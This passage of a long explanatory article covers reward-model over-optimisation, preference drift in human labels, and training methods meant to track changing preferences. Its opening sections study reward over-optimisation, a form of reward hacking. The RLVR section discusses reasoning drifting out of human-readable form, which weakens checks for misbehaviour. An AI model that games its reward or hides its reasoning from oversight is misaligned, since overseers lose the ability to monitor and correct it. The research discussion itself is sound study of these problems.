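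Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy kept the faults it had learned, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its outputs had also become less varied, which left less for further training to select from. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but blending couldn't correct the runs that had over-optimised badly. The drawback of restarting is that each round discards what the previous policy learned, so the final policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows.

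Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from extra rounds. Under their formula, splitting a given amount of optimisation into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69bd, while going from three to four adds 0.29bd. This fits the levelling off, but the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous one, the approach that did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

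Developers can also update much more often. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a policy with 9 billion parameters after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. However, it also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used this to choose which replies to compare, so fresh labels account for only part of the gain. Earlier methods of this kind had improved and then collapsed, but adding a small positive amount to every training signal prevented this. Here too, a large reward model simulated the human choices. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

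### Correcting the reward model without new labels

New labels cost money and take time. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's current outputs. They attribute over-optimisation to a combination of two conditions. The first is covariate shift, the statistical name for virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the right answers don't. The second is misspecification, meaning that no setting of the reward model's parameters would reproduce people's judgements exactly.

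A misspecified reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, so its best fit depends on which outputs it has to score. With unlimited comparisons of the original policy's outputs, training finds the best fit for those outputs. Once the policy changes, a different fit would be better, and more comparisons of the old outputs only estimate the old fit more precisely. Even if the company collected a million judgements of emails between 50 and 200 words, its reward model would still be a straight line with roughly the same slope. If the reward model could represent the true curve, enough data from that range would reveal the peak.

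The correction multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

w = (π(A) × π(B)) / (π₁(A) × π₁(B))

Here π is the current policy, π₁ is the original one, and A and B are the two replies. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of six. With unlimited data, this weighting gives the best compromise for the current policy's outputs without new labels.

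As the assistant's emails get longer, the weights increase for the longest emails in the data. A line through the true values at 150 and 200 words rises by 0.0044 points per word instead of 0.006. At 300 words, it predicts 1.80 points instead of 1.96, while the true value is 1.56. The reweighted line is more accurate nearby, but it still has no peak, because reweighting cannot add the missing judgements of long emails.

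Ackermann and colleagues train the policy for a while, reweight and retrain the reward model, and repeat. They also move the reference point for the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter model, a gold model scored the policy's summary above the reference summary 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with three stages of their method. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points.

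Reweighting may not be the main reason for these gains. When the researchers moved the KL reference but left the reward model unchanged, the success rate in a single run rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. The weights were also nearly equal. The ratio of probabilities can be enormous for a long reply, which would let a few pairs dominate training, so the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times as likely to produce then counts for at most about 1.4% more. The theory explains why a reward model goes wrong, but these experiments are weaker evidence that reweighting fixes it.

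Another option is to use unlabelled examples of the new outputs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL. The reward model learns from labelled comparisons in one setting, such as English, while a critic learns to distinguish the model's internal representations of English text from those of unlabelled Korean text. Training also adjusts the representations to make them harder for the critic to distinguish. If the critic can no longer tell them apart, what the reward model learned from English should also apply to Korean. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one plus a term proportional to the distance between the two sets of text.

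DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% on transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% on transfer from tidy text to messy internet posts. It did worst on transfer from short arguments to long essays, the test most like the growing emails. There, its scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the human grades, about the same as for two simpler methods and far below the 0.86 achieved with labelled essays. None of the tests involved a policy changing during reinforcement learning. Hiding the difference between old and new outputs is also risky, because a reward model that can't distinguish a 600-word email from a 200-word one can't penalise the extra length.

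Some recent methods update the reward model throughout training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so its scores can adapt as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) adjusts the reward model at each step using a group of the policy's latest replies. Both methods need little or no extra labelling, but neither provides new information about which of the unfamiliar outputs people prefer.

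### When the reward stays correct

A reward can stay accurate on outputs from a policy it wasn't fitted to, at least in a short run. In the frozen-reward test in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the reward was a probability that the answer was correct. Across 25,600 of the policy's own answers, these probabilities differed from the true accuracy by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more ordinary judge built on the same model.

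A policy can also change in ways that the reward doesn't measure. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in RLVR a program often checks only the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what happens to the wording of those steps. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and prove three results:

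- RLVR puts no upper limit on language drift, because the reward depends only on the answer.
- Supervised fine-tuning does put a limit on it, because the model has to imitate a fixed set of texts.
- For any limit on language drift in RLVR, some looser limit allows a higher reward.

The third result doesn't quite show that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy, though it seems to imply this. Its definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and the proof works by steadily raising the probability of the model's most likely answer, so the reasoning could stay the same. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human-like reasoning would have to attach right answers to wrong arguments. The theorem doesn't give the size of the trade-off. Sullivan and Koller point to evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model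 that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, where a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

The researchers used three small models and a set of school mathematics problems. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at various points and asked other models to guess the answer without seeing the question. Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. Reasoning from the Qwen model was about equally easy to follow after either method.

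Sullivan and Koller think the difference depends on whether the task is new to the model. Before training, Qwen gave the right answer about 61% of the time but often went on to write more questions, and much of what it learned was to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma gave the right answer only 8% and 3% of the time before training, and had to learn new behaviour. The explanation is plausible but far from established, because the evidence covers only three models and one dataset.

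Fresh labels and reweighting would not help here, because the program's scores are already correct. A developer who wants readable reasoning, for example to check it for signs of misbehaviour, has to add readability to the objective. Having another model read the reasoning may not solve the problem. Llama models trained with RLVR from different random starting points had more trouble following one another's reasoning than those trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma models.

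## How and why people's judgements change

When only the policy has changed, a developer can add new judgements to the old ones. With preference drift, the new judgements conflict with the old ones because people now judge the same outputs differently. If managers who liked an email in January dislike it in June, the developer needs to know why. The table lists four possible reasons, none of which involves the assistant changing its users' tastes.

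| Source | Example | Likely pattern in repeated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention and noise | A manager skims a draft late on a Friday | Flips in both directions, about as common after a day as after a month |
| Learning and reflection | A supplier misreads a curt email, and the manager who approved it starts to mark curt drafts down | Flips mostly in one direction, at different times for different people |
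| Changed circumstances | A parts shortage makes suppliers' goodwill more valuable, so managers prefer warmer emails | Many people flip at about the same time, and may flip back when the shortage ends |
| Deliberate revision | The company adopts its 80-word limit | Flips from a known date, only where the new rule applies |

Inattention can be mistaken for drift in one person's answers. The sources of change can also combine, as when a shortage leads the company to write a new rule about tone.

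### Unsteady answers and changed rules

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, expected gain in life years, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could do up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

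Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the other four, the features were evenly split. For each repeated comparison, the researchers identified each person's usual answer and counted how often they gave the other one. On average, people did so 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the features were evenly split. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 34% to 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one.

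These figures alone don't show that anyone's preferences changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose scores for the two patients never change picks the lower-scoring one 6% of the time if the scores differ by 2.75, and 20% of the time if they differ by 1.39. Keswani and colleagues argue that the flips were more than random noise, since they were more common when people found a comparison difficult, used more features or took longer to answer. But random noise would also cause more flips in close comparisons than in easy ones.

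To find out whether people had changed their decision rule, the researchers:

1. fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave each feature;
2. used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons;
3. measured how much more often the two models agreed than they would by chance.

If the models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The researchers then split the participants at the median on each measure.

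| | More stable decision rule | Less stable decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unsteady answers but a stable rule used many features in every session and probably wavered when the options were close. People with steadier answers, whether or not their rule was stable, came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 people whose answers and rule were both unsteady kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. They also answered faster than the group of 55, so some of them may have been careless.

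The two measures are correlated, at 0.65. Careless answers make a fitted rule change between sessions even if the person's real rule stays the same. Rules from sessions further apart agreed less, which is better evidence of drift because noise should reduce agreement as much after two days as after eight. However, this correlation was weak, at −0.12.

The unsteadiness made people's choices harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's answers using the Bradley–Terry formula was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people than for the 147. For GPT-2, an older language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points, though it did worse than the first model for all four groups. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices.

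For the 153 people, networks trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more errors the further they predicted into later sessions. The trend for the second session was not quite statistically significant. The increase was slow, and for networks trained on the first session, each doubling of the number of questions since then added about one percentage point of error or less. The same trend could have appeared if people grew tired and answered more carelessly in later sessions.

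The study allowed up to two weeks, but people who completed all five sessions took just over eight days on average. That is too short to detect slow changes in values, and participants had little reason to learn anything new about transplants during the study. They also faced no consequences for a bad choice. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only a third completed three sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious. Each repeated comparison appeared twice within a session of about 22 minutes, so the data could support a sharper test for noise. People's values rarely change that fast, so more flips between sessions than within them would be better evidence of drift.

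### Rating an answer before and after using it

People often judge a chatbot's answer before they have tried to use it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to collect a second judgement later:

1. When a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini concerned one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asked the user to rate it on several 5-point scales.
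2. BITE then checked the emails the user opened in Gmail for one on the same topic with enough words in common with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation.
3. When it found one, it showed the user the earlier conversation and asked for a new rating.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Homework accounted for 69% of the captured activity.

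| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People changed their relevance rating for about three quarters of the 71 conversations and their trust rating for more than half. Most changes were unfavourable, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five tests, one such result could easily be chance. There also seems to be little independent evidence. The test probably compared the participants, of whom there were only eight, because the p-value for clarity would be tiny if each of the 29 clarity ratings that fell counted separately.

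Noise could also explain some of the pattern. If someone's first rating is at the end of the scale, such as 5 out of 5 for clarity or the lowest score for harmfulness, carelessness in the second rating can only move it away from that end. A comparison group who rated the same conversations again without using the answers would show how much of the change came from experience.

The interviews give clearer evidence that experience matters. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful but needed YouTube for help, although this conversation wasn't among those rated through BITE. Some ratings went up, as when a participant who had asked about a school project read several papers and then raised the answer's scores for relevance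 and accuracy.

In these cases, people probably kept the same standard and learned more about whether the answer met it. The participant who asked about the policy wanted accurate information all along. This still counts as preference drift because the person judged the same output differently, but the developer should correct the label without changing the standard.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that a matching email doesn't prove the person acted on the answer, and that hindsight bias may explain some of the changes. The extension may also have encouraged people to be more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of the chatbot's tendency to agree with them.

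### When an organisation rewrites the standard

An organisation can change its labeling standard without anyone's taste changing. Labelers can apply a new rule the day they receive it, even if they preferred the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, so the dates of some revisions are public.

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, with examples of good and bad replies. If a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods, for instance, the model should list them rather than refuse. In February 2025, OpenAI revised the text to encourage thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes:

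- In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world, such as avoiding irreversible actions where possible. It also replaced its refusal style with "safe completion", meaning that the model should help as far as it safely can.
- In October 2025, it extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging emotional reliance on the model.
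- In December 2025, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17.
- In August 2026, it removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models.

These revisions affect older labels in different ways. A labeler who chose a flat refusal over a partly helpful reply in early 2025 may have followed the instructions correctly, but the same choice could be wrong under the September text. If a comparison doesn't record the user's age, it's impossible to tell whether the rules for teenagers apply. For agents, the older data may contain no relevant comparisons.

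Labels made under a rule can still be correct after the rule is removed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of advice to show working before answering a difficult calculation. Earlier models needed this advice, but newer ones learn the behaviour through reinforcement learning. An old label that favours a worked answer is still correct, although it is no longer needed.

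Suppose the company has 10,000 comparisons when it adopts the 80-word limit. Only 1,000 of them compare two drafts that are both under the limit, and those labels are still valid. In another 3,000, only one draft is under the limit, and a program can now pick it regardless of what the employee chose. In the other 6,000, both drafts are too long, so the company would no longer send either, though the employees' choices may still contain some information about tone.

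According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had trouble applying the old instructions to new situations. The old document listed separate principles, whereas the new one explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic writes in *Claude’s new constitution* that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. After a revision, Anthropic can therefore generate new rankings without asking people to compare all the responses again. However, a model trained under the old document might interpret the new one by the old standard.

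Revisions also make it harder to measure progress. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind the text. Newer models did better when OpenAI scored its models against the Model Spec, but OpenAI says a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by policies written after their release.

### Which judgement should count?

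Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else. They conclude that the answer depends on why the preference changed.

The latest judgement is a natural default because it can draw on everything the person has learned so far, but it may also be the most careless. Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. In that second case, a model trained on their final session would ignore features they took seriously when they were fresh. Later judgements can also reflect bad luck. For example, a manager might approve a clear, polite email to a supplier, then mark it down when the supplier goes bankrupt a week later and the parts never come, even though the email was as good as the manager first thought.

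An earlier judgement deserves more weight if the person made it calmly and meant it to last. A manager might decide in January that the company should never threaten suppliers, then prefer a threatening draft in June after a third late delivery. Following the January decision seems right. With the repealed policy, though, keeping the first rating would reward a confident answer that turned out to be false.

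Averaging old and new preferences can produce a target that nobody wanted at either time. If managers liked 200-word emails last year and like 60-word emails now, the average is 130 words. A reward model trained on equal numbers of old and new comparisons between a 200-word draft and a 60-word one would score the two drafts about equally.

Another option is to follow the judgement people would reach with more time and better information. This works well for the tired participants, the angry manager and the repealed policy, but careful reflection can also mislead. A manager who studies a draft for ten minutes may admire a subtle apology, but the supplier will read the email once, quickly, and miss it. The manager's first impression would have predicted the supplier's reaction better.

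It is also hard to tell which judgement is more reflective. In the kidney study, people who took longer gave slightly less steady answers, perhaps because they spent more time on hard comparisons. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons, since choices alone don't show why someone changed their mind. The company could show managers their January and June choices side by side and ask which they stand by. But their explanations might not be reliable. In the kidney study, people with the steadiest answers tended to report relying on more features than their choices suggested.

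The company is entitled to revise the rules for its own emails, so new labels should follow the 80-word limit even if some employees dislike it. But the latest rule isn't necessarily the best one. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith expect some of the thinking behind the document to look misguided later, perhaps even "deeply wrong in retrospect". A developer can prepare for this by storing each label with its date and the version of the instructions the labeler followed. If the company drops the limit because suppliers complain that the short emails leave out details they need, its old comparisons will be useful again.

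## Training methods that follow changing preferences

Old comparisons help average out noise, but they may record preferences that people no longer hold. A developer who keeps every comparison therefore gets a precise estimate of a mixture of past and present preferences. Keeping only the newest comparisons makes the estimate reflect present preferences, but it also makes it noisier.

Suppose the company collects 100 comparisons a month for a year, each between a detailed email and a brief one. In the first six months, 70% of the choices are for the detailed email, but in the last six only 30% are. Counting all 1,200 comparisons equally gives an estimated preference for detailed emails of 50%, which wasn't true in any month. The company could instead multiply a comparison's weight by 0.7 for each month since it was collected. December's comparisons then count in full, November's count 0.7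 each, and January's count about 0.02 each. The estimate falls to 34%, close to the current 30%.

The weighted estimate is less precise. The square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights gives the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be just as precise, here about 550.

| Monthly discount | Estimated share preferring detail | Equivalent number of comparisons | Typical random error |
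|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1,200 | 1.3 points |
| 0.9 | 44% | 1,060 | 1.4 points |
| 0.7 | 34% | 550 | 2.0 points |
| 0.5 | 31% | 300 | 2.6 points |
| December only | 30% | 100 | 4.6 points |

A discount of 0.5 does best here. Dropping the first six months would be better still, because the remaining 600 comparisons are all current, but the company would have to know when preferences changed. With only 10 comparisons a month, the random errors would be about three times as large, and a discount of 0.7 would beat 0.5.

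Discounting also takes time to respond to a change. With a discount of 0.7, the estimate is still 57% at the end of July, a month after the change, and falls below 50% only in August. Whether the estimate is above or below 50% can matter more than its exact value. If the reference model is equally likely to write either email and β is 0.1, the best policy writes both equally often when the estimate is 50%, but writes the brief email about 700 times as often as the detailed one when the estimate is 34%.

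### Non-stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this kind of discount to DPO. They start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which scores depend on time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B, t) − r(A, t)))

Ordinary DPO assumes that the scores never change, so after a change it treats the conflicting comparisons as labelling errors. Non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO, doesn't try to reconstruct how the scores moved. It trains a policy for the present time, T, by multiplying the DPO loss for each comparison by

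γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is when the person made the choice and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest time step has a weight of 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO, and it needs no more computation.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the policy's regret, meaning how much more reward the best policy would earn at time T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

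d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features that determine the policy's choices, B is the total amount of drift and n is the number of comparisons. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard results for fixed preferences need only four times as many. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n as the months pass, and the limit rises instead of falling.

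The proof applies to a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It also requires that some comparisons arrive at every time step, that the reference policy's replies are varied enough, and that the developer knows a limit on total drift in advance. The formula for the best γ uses that limit, which a real developer would have to guess.

The researchers simulated all the preference drift in their experiments. In one, they used survey answers about global issues and gradually moved the labels from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over 100 time steps. NS-DPO ranked new pairs of answers correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In another, they switched abruptly from one reward model's labels to another's. NS-DPO's lead reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. It matched ordinary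 DPO when nothing changed, so discounting seems to do little harm when a developer wrongly suspects drift.

These tests measured how well the model ranked existing replies, not whether people liked the replies it wrote. In one set of experiments, the researchers also used the date of the change to choose γ. But the exact value may not matter much. In a small artificial problem, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A method that kept only a fixed window of recent data was more sensitive to its window length.

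A discount based only on age also reduces the weight of judgements that still hold. If the company knows which rule changed, it can drop only the affected comparisons. Discounting is more useful when nobody knows what changed or when. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies discounting within a single long conversation, where the user's preferences may shift from one turn to the next.

### Dynamic regret

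Researchers have used a simpler problem, the dueling bandit, to study how well any method could follow changing preferences. In each round, the learner picks two options from a fixed list and finds out which one a person prefers. The regret for an option is the probability that the best option would beat it, minus 0.5. The regret for the round is the average regret of the two options picked.

Static regret compares the learner with the single best option over the whole period, while dynamic regret compares it with the best option in each round. Suppose the assistant offers two detailed drafts in each of the year's 1,200 rounds. Its static regret is zero, because always offering brief drafts would have been just as good overall. But in each of the last 600 rounds, a brief draft would have beaten a detailed one 70% of the time, so the dynamic regret is 600 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 120.

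Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, worked out how low dynamic regret can go. With S changes in preferences, K options and T rounds, the best guarantee is roughly

√(S × K × T)

Four times as many changes therefore double the regret. For gradual change, the guarantee is roughly V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any preference probability from one round to the next. Both results require the algorithm to be given the amount of change in advance. Without the number of changes, the guarantee for abrupt change becomes S × √(K × T), so four times as many changes quadruple the regret. If preferences can reverse in every round, no algorithm can track them.

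*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removed the need to know the number of changes in advance. It also counts a change only when a different option becomes the best one. In the paper's example, option 1 beats each of two other options 55% of the time, while the preference between those two reverses every round. Option 1 stays best throughout, so none of these reversals count. The algorithm drops an option once there is enough evidence against it, brings dropped options back at random times for new comparisons, and starts again when no good options are left. Its guarantee requires that, in every round, some option beats each of the others more than half the time.

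These guarantees don't apply directly to a language model, which chooses among an enormous number of possible emails. But it still has to retest rejected options, because if the assistant has stopped writing detailed emails, the managers have no chance to show that they want them again.

### Keeping preferences that haven't changed

Training a model on new preferences can also erase what it learned about old ones that people still hold, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Bai and colleagues avoided it by retraining on old and new data together. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) object in *CPPO* that this is expensive and that privacy concerns may prevent a developer from keeping the old data.

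CPPO, short for continual proximal policy optimisation, adds a penalty to PPO for changing the probabilities that the previous policy gave to its replies. It then adjusts the strength of learning and of this penalty separately for each reply:

| | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy likely to write it | Learn more, preserve more | Learn more, preserve less |
| Policy unlikely to write it | Learn more, preserve less | Learn less, preserve less |

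Replies with a middling reward or probability keep the standard weights. Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on summaries of Reddit posts, training first on posts about relationships and then on 28 other topics, and it did better than existing methods. Training on the other topics also reduced the reward model's accuracy on relationship posts from 74.4% to 69.7%, or to 72.0% with an established technique to reduce forgetting. However, the test changed only the topics, not people's preferences about what makes a good summary.

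Another option, called replay, is to mix a sample of old comparisons into the new training data. *COPR* (2024) explains why this can go wrong with DPO. The DPO loss always falls when the gap between the preferred and rejected replies widens, so each replay pushes the policy further towards writing only the preferred one. COPR instead calculates a fixed target for the policy from the formula for the best policy. With two ranked replies, COPR sets their rewards one point apart. If the previous policy was equally likely to write either and β is 1, the target is a 73–27 split, and replaying the pair doesn't push the policy past it. When the policy moves too far from its old targets, COPR increases the penalty for forgetting.

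*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts less emphasis on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. The multiplier is 0.81 if p is 10%, but only 0.01 if p is 90%. LifeAlign also replays old data. After each task, it edits the change in the model's weights by removing small components that are probably noise and halving the part that overlaps with updates from earlier tasks.

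After training on six tasks in sequence with LifeAlign, a model received an average score of 57.4 from an AI judge, compared with 49.1 for replay alone and 46.1 for CPPO. Training on all six tasks at once gave 57.0. Editing the weights without the new loss gave 55.6, so most of the gain over replay came from the editing. With Mistral, the advantage was smaller, at 60.1 to 59.4.

Forgetting is not inevitable even without such methods. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one goal and then on another. They measured how often the trained model favoured the preferred reply more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means training had no overall effect.

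| Dataset | First goal | Second goal | First goal before second stage | First goal after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose | Coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent | Verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
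| UltraFeedback | Follow instructions | Honest | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honest | Follow instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Training on either instruction-following or honesty improved the other, but training on harmlessness lowered helpfulness by about 10 points in both datasets that tested it. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the average gap for helpfulness grew during harmlessness training even as accuracy fell, so the average combined large improvements on some pairs with declines on others.

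Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that the losses occur because training for the second goal pushes directly against the first. The updates for the two goals were nearly perpendicular, at angles between 88 and 91 degrees. Forgetting may instead come from indirect changes or from a lack of examples of the first goal during later training, in which case replay should help. They call this evidence suggestive because it covers one model and only the small set of added parameters that they trained.

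None of these experiments shows what to do when an old preference is wrong. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish forgetting, in which a behaviour that people still want gets worse, from conflict, in which two norms are incompatible. They conclude that most methods address only forgetting. In the company's case, the assistant should still avoid blaming suppliers but stop writing 200-word emails. COPR would train the assistant to keep both habits if its stored examples included both. LifeAlign might weaken the correction, because an update that shortens emails probably overlaps with the one that lengthened them. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping safety rules in frozen parts of the model and putting preferences about helpfulness in small modules that a developer can update, though someone still has to decide which preferences belong in each.

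### Learning from follow-up messages

People often reveal what they want in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which trains on these messages without asking for ratings or comparisons. Despite its name, SDPO isn't a form of DPO.

1. The model replies to a request, and the user sends another message.
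2. The same model calculates how likely each token of its reply would have been if it had seen that message beforehand.
3. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose, and less likely if it fell.

The signal for each token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Suppose the assistant opens an email with "Hey", and the manager asks for a more formal version. If adding that request to the model's context lowers the probability of "Hey" from 20% to 5%, the signal is −1.39, and training makes future emails less likely to start that way.

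Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations from a collection where users often corrected or complained about replies. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model improved slightly on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on a random sample of conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval.

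To test changing preferences, the researchers used other language models to simulate users. In one test, a simulated user preferred one style, such as concise and casual, for the first 250 interactions and then switched to the opposite. The model quickly unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. In a separate test with 1,500 interactions, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences, one every 500 interactions. The model learned each new preference and largely kept the earlier ones. The company wants the model to drop preferences that have been reversed and keep the rest, but no test checked for both at once.

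The simulated users were also easier to learn from than real ones would be, because they had a fixed profile and expressed it in their messages. Real users give one-off instructions. A manager who asks for one formal email to an angry supplier may not want every email to be formal, but the training signal could be the same as if they did. Satisfied users may simply leave, and then the method learns nothing from them.

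### Retraining or changing the instructions

The company could also put its 80-word limit in the assistant's prompt. The change would take effect at once, and deleting the line would undo it. Retraining takes longer and is harder to reverse, but it can teach habits that are difficult to describe.

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared training a model on a user's interactions with describing the user's preferences in the prompt. Their simulated user liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After 200 interactions, the trained 4-billion-parameter model won more than 95% of comparisons with the original model. It also matched and sometimes beat the original when the original was given a full description of the user's preferences. This shows that training can recover a preference that nobody has written down, but a larger model might make better use of the description. A written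 description also has the advantage that the user can read and correct it.

Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt during ordinary DPO, which made no meaningful difference. This is weak evidence about whether instructions in general would help, because a time step doesn't describe what people want.

A reward model can also adapt through its prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving it examples of a person's choices instead of retraining it for each new set of preferences. The paper argues that choices alone don't contain enough information, so it adds how long the person took to answer. This is plausible because people tend to hesitate when two options are close, but they may also answer slowly because they were distracted.

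It makes sense for the company to use the prompt for explicit rules that are likely to change, and training for habits that are stable or hard to state. It would also need to update the reward. If it put the word limit in the prompt but kept training against the old reward model, training would still favour long emails and could teach the assistant to ignore the limit.

### Telling a real change from noise

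None of these methods can reliably detect whether people have changed their minds. NS-DPO discounts every old comparison, whether or not preferences have changed. CPPO labels a reply "noisy" when the policy rarely generates it and the reward model gives it a low score, which doesn't show whether people judged it wrongly. SDPO makes almost no update when the next message is unrelated to the reply, but Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model.

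Work on dueling bandits comes closest. Kleine Buening and Saha count a change in preferences as significant once every option has built up a regret of at least √(K × n) over some stretch of n rounds, where K is the number of options. If preferences between two kinds of email reverse from 70–30 to 30–70, the old favourite reaches this level after about 50 rounds. A reversal from 55–45 to 45–55 takes about 800 rounds. A reversal that people soon undo may never count as significant.

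Small changes are hard to detect with any method. Suppose the share of managers who prefer detail falls from 52.5% to 47.5% halfway through the year, and the company has 600 comparisons from each half. The difference between the two estimates has a typical random error of 2.9 points, so a real change of 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

Even a lasting, statistically clear shift may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The company might have hired new managers in July, or the drafts might have changed. Showing the same managers the same pairs again would rule out both explanations, though Keswani and colleagues found that answers can vary even then.

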